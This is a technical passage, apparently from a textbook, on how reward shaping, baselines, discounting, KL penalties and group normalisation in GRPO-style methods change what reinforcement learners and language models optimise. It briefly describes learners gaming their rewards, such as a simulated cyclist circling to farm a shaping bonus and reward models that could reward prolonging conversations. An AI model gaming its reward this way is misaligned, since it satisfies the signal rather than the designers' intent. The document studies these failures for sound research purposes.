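Designers often add rewards for progress, because a learner rewarded only at the goal may take very long to find it. These extra rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described a simulated cyclist that was supposed to ride to a goal and received a seemingly reasonable extra reward on the way. It learned to ride in a loop and collect the extra reward repeatedly.

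Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids such problems:

F = γΦ(S′) − Φ(S)

The *potential* Φ can be any function of the state. Moving to a state with a higher potential earns a bonus, but leaving it again brings a penalty at least as large, so the agent gains nothing by riding in circles. Conversely, any other change to the rewards, apart from positive rescaling, can make a bad policy optimal in some environment, so a designer who uses one needs to know more about the task.

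The proof of safety is another sum in which most terms cancel. Over an episode of N steps,

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(S_N) − Φ(S₀)

If the potential is zero where the episode ends, only Φ(S₀) remains. The learner can't influence its starting state, so this term acts as a baseline.

In the drive-home example, the potential can be the driver's value estimate at each point, which is −30 at the office and 0 at the front door. The shaped rewards for the five legs are −10, +5, −5, −3 and 0, the same as the TD errors. They add up to −13, which is the original return of −43 plus 30. Every other route home from the office would also gain 30, so the ranking of routes doesn't change.

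A TD error is a shaped reward whose potential is the critic's estimate. Schulman and colleagues use this to interpret generalised advantage estimation (GAE) as a sum of shaped rewards, discounted by γλ instead of the larger γ. They also show that shaping subtracts the potential Φ(S) from both Q and V, so their difference, the advantage, is unchanged.

The earlier argument that the TD error can't be what learning raises depends on a critic that keeps adjusting until the errors average zero. But if the designer froze the critic and treated its TD errors as rewards, maximising their discounted sum would be the same task as maximising the original return.

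Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that shaping can make a learner prefer the worse action if the potential is not zero at the end of an episode. In his example, one action leads to a final state with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another leads to a final state with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Leaving out the potential of the previous state, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. For any γ above 10/99, the learner prefers the first action, despite its reward of 0. To prevent this, Grześ sets the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including when it runs out of time.

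The same formula explains why adding a constant to every reward can cause problems. In a discounted task, adding c at each step is shaping with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state. This is harmless in a task that never ends. In an episode that ends, the last state has a nonzero potential, and its effect on the return depends on how many steps the learner took to get there.

Shaping can still change how fast a learner improves. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Eric Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learners. One receives shaping rewards, and the other receives none but starts with estimates that are higher by Φ(S) in every state S. If both have the same experiences, their TD errors are identical at every step. As long as their past errors have matched, the second learner's estimates remain higher by Φ(S). This difference adds γΦ(S′) − Φ(S) to its next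 error, and the shaping reward adds the same amount to the first learner's error. If they also choose actions by comparing estimates within a state, as nearly all Q-learners do, they will behave identically too.

Shaping leaves the implied objective unchanged, but it changes the multiplier and adds the designer's guess about which states are good. A bad guess can slow learning considerably. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that a learner searching for a goal may need exponentially many steps if its initial estimates are too low, but only polynomially many in a deterministic environment if they are too high.

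Reward shaping may not help much even when the potential equals the true optimal values. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested this case on a 25-by-25 grid. With this potential, every best move has a shaped reward of zero, and every other move has a negative one. If the learner's estimates start at zero, the estimate for a best move stays at zero, the same as for a move the learner has never tried. Starting the estimates slightly below zero solves this, because the estimate for a best move then rises above those for untried moves as soon as the learner tries it.

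### Baselines that lead to different final policies

The baseline theorem is about the average update at a fixed policy. But each update changes the policy, and so changes the data the learner collects next. Two learners with the same average update at every policy can therefore end up with different policies.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Beyond variance reduction*, mainly with the *natural policy gradient*, which corrects each update for how strongly the parameters affect the policy's probabilities. In a softmax choice, this amounts to adding α(r − b)/π(a) to the logit of the chosen action, so rare actions cause large changes.

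The simplest example has two levers that pay 1 and 0, with a baseline of −1. Subtracting the baseline from each reward gives multipliers of 2 and 1, so pulling either lever makes the learner more likely to pull it again. When 100 learners ran for 200 steps at each of three step sizes, between 5% and 22% settled on the lever that pays nothing, with more failures at larger step sizes. A constant baseline between 0 and 1 prevents this, because every pull then makes the better lever more likely to be chosen.

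The usual explanation, that a good baseline works by reducing variance, could still account for that example. To rule this out, Chung and colleagues used three levers with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and calculated the baseline that minimises variance. Adding ½ to this baseline increases the variance as much as subtracting ½ does. They ran 15 learners with each baseline, all starting with a probability of about 0.6% of choosing the best lever and 88% of choosing the worst. With the higher baseline, every learner reached the best lever. With the lower baseline, the learners committed to a lever quickly, and some chose the one with a reward of 0.7. Some learners with the minimum-variance baseline also chose that lever.

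This happens because the minimum-variance baseline can fall below 0.7, which gives the middle lever a positive multiplier, so each pull makes another more likely. Any baseline between 0.7 and 1 makes that multiplier negative. Chung and colleagues proved that such a baseline leads to the best lever with probability 1, although its updates are noisier. They found a similar pattern on a grid of four rooms, where two nearby rooms each held a goal with a small reward and the farthest room held the goal with the largest. Learners with the lowest baseline got stuck on a policy that reached no goal. Those with higher baselines earned more but had not fully converged by the end of the experiment.

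In *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023) proved that the natural policy gradient finds the best action with probability 1 if the baseline is the true value of the state and, when rewards are noisy, the step size meets certain conditions. With positive rewards and no baseline, the method can settle permanently on a worse action. This can happen with the levers paying 10 and 11, since dividing both rewards by 11 has the same effect as dividing the step size by 11.

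Their explanation depends on how fast a learner stops trying alternatives. Suppose the chance of trying anything else is ½ on the first step and halves each time the learner repeats its choice. The probability that it never tries anything else is ½ × ¾ × ⅞ × …, or about 29%. If the chance instead falls as ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the product is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × …, which shrinks to zero, so the learner will eventually try something else.

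Without a baseline, repeating an action adds a fixed amount to its logit each time, and the chance of trying others falls exponentially. With the state's value as baseline, the update to the logit is scaled by r(a) − V(S). As the learner comes to choose action a almost every time, V(S) approaches r(a) and the update approaches zero. The chance of trying another action falls no faster than 1/t, where t is the number of repetitions. The learner keeps exploring because repeating its usual action barely raises that action's logit, even though the action still earns its full reward.

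Variance can't explain the difference, because it grows without limit in both cases as the policy approaches certainty. However, the guarantee can be slow to take effect. Mei and colleagues simulated 20 actions with noisy rewards and gave the second-best action an initial probability of 88%. The learner needed about eight million updates to switch to the best one, a gain from 0.95 to 0.97.

These failures are less severe for the ordinary policy gradient. Chung and colleagues proved that it converges to the better of two levers in their example, although in practice a negative baseline can keep it near the worse one for a long time. The failures arise because the policy being updated also picks the actions it learns from. Chung and colleagues showed that the natural gradient works with any bounded baseline if a separate policy picks the actions and tries each of them often enough, and the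 updates correct for the difference between the two policies.

### Discounted updates that follow no gradient

A baseline leaves the average update equal to the gradient of expected return, but discounting as most algorithms implement it does not. If the objective is the expected discounted return from the start of an episode, its gradient contains the discount twice. The multiplier at step t discounts the rewards that come after t, and a separate factor γᵗ shrinks the whole update at that step because rewards from then on count for less in the objective. Most algorithms keep the discount inside the multiplier and omit the separate factor. Omitting it is attractive in practice because, at γ = 0.99, it would cut the update at step 500 to 0.7% of its size, and the learner would hardly learn from late steps.

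*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that researchers have often mistaken the shortened formula for the gradient of the discounted objective. Nota and Thomas proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (2019) that, in general, the formula isn't the gradient of any function.

Their counterexample has two states. In the first, the learner goes on to the second with probability p₁, and otherwise the episode ends. In the second, it collects a reward of 1 with probability p₂, and otherwise gets nothing. Each probability has its own logit. The average updates are

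first logit: γ p₁(1 − p₁) p₂

second logit: p₁ p₂(1 − p₂)

As with TD(0), the updates can be the gradient of a function only if the two parameters influence each other's updates equally. Raising the second logit changes the first logit's update at the rate γp₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂), while raising the first changes the second's at the same rate without the γ. When γ < 1, these rates differ, so the updates are not the gradient of any function. Restoring the outer factor would multiply the second update by γ and make the pair the gradient of γp₁p₂.

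In this example, the learner still ends up collecting the reward, because both updates are positive for any γ above 0. In another example from Nota and Thomas, the same kind of update leads to the worst possible policy. The learner has a single parameter, so it must choose the good action with the same probability p in every state, and γ is 0. In the first state, the good action pays +1 and the bad one pays −1. In the second, the good action pays −2 and leads to +100, while the bad one pays +2 and leads to −100.

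With γ = 0, the multiplier contains only the immediate reward. The first state contributes 2p(1 − p) to the average update and the second contributes −4p(1 − p), so p falls until the learner always takes the bad action. Its total reward is then −99, when it could have been +99. Even by the discounted objective, which here counts only the first reward, it earns −1 instead of +1. The outer factor would have removed the second state's contribution, and p would have risen. Setting γ to 0 is extreme, but Nota and Thomas say that longer tasks can produce the same failure with γ at 0.99 or higher. Neural networks also routinely share parameters between states, as this learner does.

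They then checked the eight policy-gradient algorithms in Stable Baselines, a popular software library. All eight omit the outer factor, and only one of the original papers pointed this out. Two of the papers gave incorrect formulas for the gradient.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to all eight algorithms. It covers updates that a learner sums over each episode while following its current policy, but several of the algorithms use extra terms and corrections that it doesn't cover. An update can also improve an objective without being its gradient. Methods that omit the factor have worked well for years, and Nota and Thomas regard the reason as an open question.

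Schulman and colleagues avoid the mistaken claim because their stated objective is undiscounted reward. Lambert reports that training language models on human feedback normally uses γ = 1, because the score applies to the whole answer. The outer factor is then always 1, so leaving it out changes nothing.

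## Penalised and group-normalised rewards in language-model training

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, it usually receives a single score after the last token. For mathematics and code, a checking program often gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For open-ended requests, the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. The training program then turns the score into a multiplier. It may subtract a penalty if the answer strays from an earlier version of the model, and it may compare the answer with others to the same prompt and rescale the difference. Some of these steps also change the objective that training implicitly optimises.

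### The KL penalty

The charge for straying takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The trainer keeps a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the *reference model*, and compares how probable the two models find the answer. For a prompt x and an answer y,

penalised reward = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

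The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the model's own answers is the KL divergence, so the objective is expected reward minus β times the divergence.

Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, β is 0.1 and the log ratio is 12. The penalised reward is then 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so without a baseline the update would make the correct answer less likely. If the baseline is the average penalised reward of the other answers, and that average is −0.5, the multiplier is +0.3 and the update makes the answer more likely. A log ratio of 12 means that the trained model is about 160,000 times as likely as the reference to write this exact answer. Log ratios add up over tokens, so a 300-token answer reaches 12 if each token is about 4% more likely.

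*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the program gives the score at the last token and applies a penalty at each token. Lambert explains that algorithms use these penalties differently. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method and long the standard choice, keeps them separate, so each token can have its own multiplier. Leave-one-out methods subtract their sum from the score, so all tokens in an answer share one multiplier.

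The policy that maximises the penalised objective has a simple form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) − β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = β log Z(x)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the answer, so at the optimum every answer to a prompt has the same penalised reward. Every advantage is then zero and learning stops, even though the unpenalised reward is still 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones.

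If the reference model is right 1% of the time and β is 0.1, the optimal policy is right 99.6% of the time, and every answer, right or wrong, has a penalised reward of 0.54 under that policy. With rewards of 0 and 1, the log ratio at the optimum can never exceed 1/β, or 10 here. The answer with a log ratio of 12 is therefore more likely than it would be under the optimal policy, and making it less likely improves the objective.

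Trainers sometimes replace the reference model with the current one partway through. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds of this with penalty coefficient β, each run to its optimum, end at the same policy as a single round with coefficient β/k. Ten rounds at 0.1 thus allow as much drift as one round at 0.01. In the paper's experiments, the two approaches gave similar reward-model scores, but resetting the reference did clearly better on the true reward, which the reward model was meant to approximate. The formula describes only where training would end if run to its optimum, and the path training takes evidently affects the result too.

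### A penalty in the reward and a penalty in the loss

A designer can subtract the penalty from the reward, as above, or add it to the loss, the quantity that the software differentiates and minimises. Lambert notes that PPO traditionally does the first and GRPO the second:

loss = policy-gradient loss + β × estimated KL divergence

With this placement the multiplier contains no penalty, and the penalty contributes a gradient of its own.

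The two placements would be equivalent if the software differentiated the true divergence, but computing that requires summing over every possible answer, so the software differentiates an estimate based on sampled answers instead. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that this usually gives the wrong gradient, even when the estimate is right on average.

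The model's parameters affect the divergence by changing both the log ratio of each answer and which answers the model writes. *Advantage Matching* (2026) separates the gradient in the same way. Differentiating an estimate computed on existing answers captures only the first effect. For the plain log ratio, that part is the average of ∇ log π(y|x), which is zero for the same reason that a baseline drops out. A log ratio in the loss therefore adds noise but doesn't pull the model towards the reference. Putting the same log ratio in the reward gives the correct gradient.

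GRPO programs commonly use a different estimate. With u = π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x), it is

u − 1 − log u

Since u averages to 1, this also averages to the KL divergence, and it usually varies less. But Tang and Munos show that its gradient averages to the gradient of the divergence with the two models swapped, KL(π_ref, π). The optimum is then a different policy:

π(y|x) = β π_ref(y|x) / (λ − r(x, y))

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier example, with a reference model that is right 1% of the time and β = 0.1, this policy is right 90% of the time instead of 99.6%. The swapped divergence grows without limit as the model abandons answers that the reference would give, so about a tenth of the probability stays on wrong answers.

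That calculation treats the whole answer as one choice. Adding the penalty to the loss token by token also leaves out how an early token affects the divergence at later ones. Tang and Munos find that the resulting update doesn't correspond to any standard divergence between whole answers.

By contrast, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) lists a third estimate, half the square of the log ratio, as biased for the divergence but unbiased for its gradient, provided the current model wrote the answers. How accurately an estimate measures the divergence is therefore a poor guide to which one to use in a loss.

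Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the two common estimates in both places. They trained two openly available models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on competition mathematics, with coefficients from 0.05 to 1.

| Estimate | Placement | Average gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| log(π/π_ref) | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| log(π/π_ref) | Loss | Zero | Unstable at several coefficients |
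| u − 1 − log u | Reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every coefficient |
| u − 1 − log u | Loss | Biased, but still pulls towards the reference | Stable |

Putting the log ratio in the reward gave better models than the other stable option. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were not part of the training. Llama's were 16% higher on mathematics and 4% higher on the sciences.

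In both stable set-ups, smaller coefficients gave higher accuracy on the mathematics test during training. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how to apply a penalty than about whether to use one, and Lambert reports that many programs for training reasoning now omit it. However, Shah and colleagues found that when older copies of the model write the training answers, a common way to save time, both stable set-ups prevented breakdowns that occurred without a penalty.

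### Eight answers to one prompt

GRPO has no critic. It samples a group of G answers to the same prompt, computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their rewards, and gives answer i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Every token in the answer receives this multiplier. Three related methods change one step each, along with other details that don't matter here:

- *Leave-one-out*, or RLOO, uses rᵢ minus the mean reward of the other answers and doesn't divide by σ.
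- *Dr. GRPO*, short for "GRPO Done Right", uses rᵢ − μ.
- *DAPO*, or Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization, keeps GRPO's formula but discards groups in which σ is zero and samples others to replace them.

If one of eight answers is correct and receives a reward of 1, while the other seven receive 0, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) = 0.331, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.875/0.331 = 2.65.

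| Correct answers | GRPO, correct answer | GRPO, wrong answer | Dr. GRPO, correct answer | Leave-one-out, correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 4 of 8 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.571 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.125 | 0.143 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

The correct answer's reward is 1 in every row, but its GRPO multiplier ranges from 2.65 to 0. DAPO uses GRPO's multipliers in the first three rows and skips the group in the last row.

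Dr. GRPO's baseline looks illegitimate, because the group mean includes the reward of the very answer it is subtracted from, and a baseline must not depend on the action. The damage turns out to be trivial. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that

rᵢ − μ = (G − 1)/G × (rᵢ − mean of the others)

In a group of eight, Dr. GRPO's advantages are always 7/8 of the leave-one-out advantages, which are unbiased. A slightly larger learning rate compensates for the difference.

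### The standard deviation as the size of the update

Dividing by σ looks like routine rescaling, but for rewards of 0 and 1 it has a precise effect. Write s₊ for the average of ∇ log π(y|x) over the group's correct answers and s₋ for the average over its wrong ones. A fraction μ of the answers are correct and have the advantage (1 − μ)/σ. The remaining 1 − μ have the advantage −μ/σ. Leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, the group's average update is

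μ × (1 − μ)/σ × s₊ − (1 − μ) × μ/σ × s₋ = [μ(1 − μ)/σ] × (s₊ − s₋)

The variance of rewards that are 0 or 1 is μ(1 − μ), so the fraction in square brackets is σ²/σ, and the update is

σ × (s₊ − s₋)

Bay and Yearick call this the *group-standard-deviation identity*. The update points from the wrong answers towards the correct ones, and its length is scaled by σ, the number in the advantage's denominator. The length equals σ only when s₊ − s₋ has length 1, as it does in their one-parameter example. In a real network that difference varies from prompt to prompt.

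Without the division by σ, as in Dr. GRPO, the scale is σ². A group with one correct answer in eight then gets 44% of the scale of an evenly split group, compared with 66% under GRPO. Both methods learn most from evenly split groups, but dividing by σ reduces the gap between these and less evenly split groups.

### The arcsine objective

Let p be the model's chance of answering a prompt correctly. Averaged over many groups, the undivided update follows the gradient of p, apart from the constant factor above. In a large group, σ is close to √(p(1 − p)), so GRPO's average update is close to

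∇p / √(p(1 − p))

GRPO scales the gradient of p, the probability of answering a prompt correctly, by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is the derivative of 2 arcsin √p. Over a set of prompts, GRPO therefore raises the average of 2 arcsin √p, while leave-one-out and Dr. GRPO raise the average of p, which is accuracy.

Average accuracy and the arcsine score can rank two models differently. A model that solves one prompt 80% of the time and another 50% of the time has an average accuracy of 65% and an arcsine score of 1.89. A model that solves them 99% and 30% of the time has a lower average accuracy, 64.5%, but a higher arcsine score, 2.05, because a small gain in accuracy raises the arcsine score more near 0% or 100% than near 50%.

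More generally, Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, prove that the average update at any group size is the gradient of some function of p if an answer's multiplier depends only on whether it is correct and how many of the other answers are correct. GRPO with rewards of 0 and 1 therefore has an implied objective in the strict sense, which TD(0) and the usual discounted policy updates lack. A method that averages only over the correct answers approximately maximises log p. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation approximately maximises the log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)].

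Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself. With a single prompt, maximising any of them also maximises p, and a model flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly would maximise all of them. The choice matters when improving the model's answers to one prompt worsens its answers to another, and it can also affect how fast the model learns.

Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, work in the opposite direction, from an objective to the advantages. A designer can pick an objective F(p) and multiply the leave-one-out advantages by F′, evaluated at the group's share of correct answers, so this factor can determine what training optimises. If users will try K answers and need only one to be right, a sensible objective is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, whose derivative is K(1 − p)ᴷ⁻¹. For K = 8, a prompt that the model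 solves 5% of the time gets about 90 times the weight of one it solves half the time.

### Difficulty bias or adaptive step size

According to Bay and Yearick, Dr. GRPO drops the division because it biases training towards very easy and very hard questions. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates, they calculate that the division raises these questions' share of the gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%. The extra weight isn't necessarily bad. In their simulation with 6,000 one-parameter prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them.

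The large-group formula also exaggerates the effect. It gives a prompt with a 1% success rate five times the weight of one at 50%. But a group of eight with both right and wrong answers has a standard deviation between 0.33 and 0.5. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) points out that dividing by this standard deviation is within a factor of about 1.5 of dividing by a constant. Averaged over groups of eight, the weight on ∇p is 1.86 at a success rate of 50% and approaches 2.65 as the rate falls to zero, a ratio of only 1.4. Most groups for a very hard prompt contain no correct answer, so the formula's large weights do not occur.

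In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) interpret the same division by the standard deviation σ as an adaptive step size. A safe optimisation step is shorter where the objective has high curvature, meaning that its gradient changes quickly. Ge and colleagues prove that a prompt's curvature is at most proportional to its reward variance p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. A prompt with a success rate near 0% or 100% must therefore have low curvature and can tolerate a longer step, while one near 50% may have high curvature. Over a neighbourhood large enough to contain the step, their bound is proportional to σ instead, which is why they consider σ a suitable divisor.

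The proof that GRPO converges faster assumes exact gradients, one correct answer per question and a simplified policy. The speed-up appears in the bounds when the standard deviation of the rewards, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4, the value for a success rate of 20% or 80%. In experiments on two sets of mathematics problems, dividing by the standard deviation helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters, mainly in the middle of training. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the difference was too small to detect.

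The theorem also assumes that learning from one prompt doesn't affect the others. The two interpretations then can't conflict, because each prompt improves on its own and reweighting changes only how fast. A difficulty bias in the final model can arise only if prompts compete for the same parameters, which the theorem assumes they don't. Ge and colleagues found that the gradients of different prompts were nearly independent in the middle of training and more entangled late on. The step-size interpretation therefore seems right for the middle phase, and a bias in the final model is more plausible towards the end. Either effect is probably modest when rewards are 0 or 1, given groups of eight and no visible difference at 7 billion parameters.

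### Groups that teach nothing

When all answers in a group have the same reward, every advantage is zero. For a prompt with success rate p and a group of G answers, this happens with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. In groups of eight, the probability is under 1% for a prompt with a 50% success rate and 66% for one with a 5% success rate. Bay and Yearick put the figure for Big-Math as a whole at 44%.

DAPO discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that the advantages in the remaining groups are biased, and that dividing by σ rescales the bias without removing it. If the model answers a prompt correctly 95% of the time, the true advantage of a correct answer is 0.05. But in the groups of eight that remain, a correct answer's reward is on average about 0.145 above the group mean, because the all-correct groups, where the difference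 would be zero, have been discarded.

If DAPO replaces each discarded group with one from a freshly drawn prompt, the average update becomes larger but keeps its direction, so it doesn't shift towards easy prompts. The discarded groups are those whose answers all receive the same reward, and they contributed nothing to the update. An easy prompt's average update is larger when its group is kept, but its group is kept less often, and the two effects cancel exactly.

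The lack of signal also occurs without groups. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that the exact gradient of expected reward for a prompt is small whenever the standard deviation of its reward is small. Their upper bound is proportional to the standard deviation to the power ⅔. It holds however far the expected reward is from its maximum, so the gradient is zero even when all the model's answers are equally bad.

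They looked for such prompts in seven text-generation tasks, using the older models GPT-2 and T5, and found many in three of them. Two of these three tasks were answering questions about stories and describing tables in a sentence. In both, the models tended to continue the text instead of doing the task, so nearly all their answers scored low. The initial standard deviation of a prompt's reward correlated with how much reinforcement learning changed its average reward, at 0.48 and 0.46 in the two tasks. With supervised training, in which the model imitates good answers, the correlations were only 0.05 and 0.16.

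The Adam optimiser makes updates insensitive to the overall scale of rewards, but it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so a prompt with almost no gradient remains negligible next to the others. GRPO divides separately for each prompt, but this can't help when a group contains no correct answer, which is true of 99% of groups of eight at a success rate of one in a thousand. A short phase of supervised training before reinforcement learning did help. For some datasets, reinforcement learning after supervised training on 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them.

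### Small differences that the division magnifies

When every reward is 0 or 1, a group's standard deviation is either zero or fairly large. Fractional rewards can make it tiny, and dividing by it then produces advantages as large for trivial reward differences as for substantial ones.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* gives an example from recommendation systems, where the reward for a suggested item is the share of people who named it. If 40 people responded and one answer in the group matches a single person's choice, that answer can receive the same advantage as one that matches all 40. One run with such rewards diverged, with its KL divergence rising from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. Another run, with a different model and a control on answer length, trained normally, so the paper treats this magnification of small rewards as a worst case.

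The same thing happens when the reward has several parts. Trainers often add a side reward for brevity that counts fully only if the answer is correct. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, studied this with GDPO, a variant of GRPO that normalises each part of the reward within the group before adding them up. Suppose all eight answers are correct and one is slightly too long. The correctness scores are identical and drop out, so only brevity remains. The long answer gets a total of −2.47, whether its brevity score is lower by 0.01 or by 0.5. In another group, four answers are correct and brief and four are wrong. Each wrong answer gets −1.87. Being a little wordy among correct answers therefore costs more than being wrong. (Their standard deviation divides by G − 1, which is why the figure is −2.47 and not −2.65.)

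GRPO adds the parts of the reward before normalising, but this doesn't avoid the problem. The long answer again gets −2.47, and a wrong answer in the second group gets only −0.94. A KL penalty inside a normalised reward would behave the same way. If all eight answers are correct, only their penalties differ, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies those differences however small β is.

These groups become common as a model improves. In the last 20 steps of one run with Qwen3-4B-Base, all the answers were correct in 16% of the mathematics groups. Leng and colleagues found that, compared with that run, ignoring the side rewards raised the mathematics score by 7.9 points but lowered the writing score by 5.3. Side rewards can carry useful information, so deleting them isn't a general solution.

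Their own method adjusts each side reward just enough that an answer with a lower main score never gets a higher side reward than one with a higher main score. In the default version, all answers with a perfect main score also get the same side reward. Averaged over mathematics, code, instruction-following and writing, the method beat seven other ways of computing advantages, as well as dropping the side rewards, on all three models tested.

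### How normalisation tilts forecasts

Davis and Recht's conclusion that all the objectives agree on a single prompt depends on each answer having a fixed reward. In forecasting, the reward also depends on how the event turns out. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search for news and give probabilities for future events. They scored it with the Brier score, a squared-error measure that gives the best expected score for reporting honest probabilities.

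If a model reports probability p for an event, its reward is, up to a constant factor, −(1 − p)² if the event happens and −p² if it doesn't. Suppose the true chance is 80% and the reports in a group are scattered closely around that. A small change in p then changes the reward four times as much if the event doesn't happen as if it does. All answers in a group face the same outcome, so the standard deviation of the group's rewards, σ, is four times larger in groups where the event didn't happen. Dividing by σ therefore shrinks the updates from those groups four times as much as the updates from the others.

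The model therefore learns as though non-events were four times rarer. The odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1, and the update pulls the reports towards 94%. When they get there, the imbalance is larger still, and the pull continues towards certainty. The general formula that Ye and colleagues derive for large groups replaces the true probability q(k) of each outcome k by a number proportional to

q(k) / (σ_k + ε)

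where σ_k is the standard deviation of the rewards when outcome k occurs and ε is a small constant. With more than two outcomes, the tilt can also flatten the forecast or shift probability sideways. Subtracting the group's mean does no such harm.

In their experiments, dividing by σ made the probability scores worse but left the accuracy of the model's top choice largely unchanged. This fits the example, where the same outcome is most likely at both 80% and 94%. Checking only the top choice's accuracy would therefore miss the distortion.

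### Reward models that may have learned advantages

So far, the score has been treated as a reward from which the training program computes the advantage. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that a reward model fitted to human preferences may already produce an advantage.

To build such a model, engineers show people two segments of behaviour and ask which is better. They then fit a function g so that

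P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(sum of g over the first − sum of g over the second)])

The standard assumption is that people compare the rewards collected within each segment, which makes g a reward function. In the drive-home example, where the reward is −1 per minute, two ten-minute clips might both start half an hour from home, one with the driver heading home and the other with the driver heading the opposite way. Both collect −10, so under this assumption viewers should be indifferent, but most would surely prefer the clip in which the driver heads home.

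Knox and colleagues suggest that people judge by *regret*, how much a segment loses compared with the best possible behaviour. The first clip has no regret, and the second has a regret of 20 minutes because it leaves the driver 40 minutes from home instead of 20. Regret is the negative of the summed optimal advantages, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which compare each action with the best policy instead of the current one. If people choose this way, the function that best fits their choices is A*, although the engineers call it a reward.

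Treating A* as a reward leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever the discount, because A* is in effect the true reward after potential-based shaping with V* as the potential. In simulated grid tasks, Q-learning learned faster from an estimated A* than from the true reward.

Using the estimate g as a reward is risky because the data may not determine its zero point. When the two segments have equal length, adding a constant to g doesn't change the fit. As with any constant added to every reward, too high a value makes a learner prolong the task, here by going in circles, and too low a value makes it stop early. Knox and colleagues compared using g as a reward with taking the highest-scoring action in each state. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the total reward around the best available loop correctly predicted which would do better.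 Including segments that continue after the task has ended, when nothing more can be gained or lost, moved the zero point closer to where it should be.

To train InstructGPT and ChatGPT, people compared single responses, and the program then maximised each response's score without counting later turns of the conversation. This is equivalent to a discount of 0 between turns, although there is usually no discount between the tokens of one response. If the score is a reward, ignoring later turns needs a justification, and Knox and colleagues find none. If the score is an optimal advantage, it already includes the response's effect on everything that follows. It also already measures the response against the best one available, so when PPO subtracts a baseline, it adds a second comparison, with the model's current average.

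The evidence for this is indirect. Earlier work by the same group found that regret explained a set of human preferences better than summed reward did. But for chatbots trained one response at a time, both interpretations lead to the same program, so its success isn't evidence for one over the other. The interpretations diverge when a model is trained on whole conversations by adding up the scores of its responses. If those scores are advantages with an undetermined zero point, a constant offset that is slightly too high in each score will reward the model for keeping the conversation going.

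## Experiments that alter the signal in game and control learners

In a task that never ends, adding 100 to every reward or multiplying every reward by 1,000 leaves the best policies unchanged, but either change can stop a learner from learning. Researchers found this by keeping a game or a simulated robot the same, changing how the program turns reward into an update, and comparing scores on the original scale. If nothing else differs between two groups of learners, a consistent difference in their behaviour must come from that change. Few of the experiments isolate the change completely, partly because a step size that suits one signal may not suit another.

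### Reward clipping in Atari games

In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published the deep Q-network (DQN), which combines Q-learning with a neural network. It learned to play many Atari games with the same settings, although the games' rewards differ greatly in size. No reward in Pong is larger than 1, while eating a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600 points. DQN therefore clipped every reward and every TD error to the range from −1 to 1.

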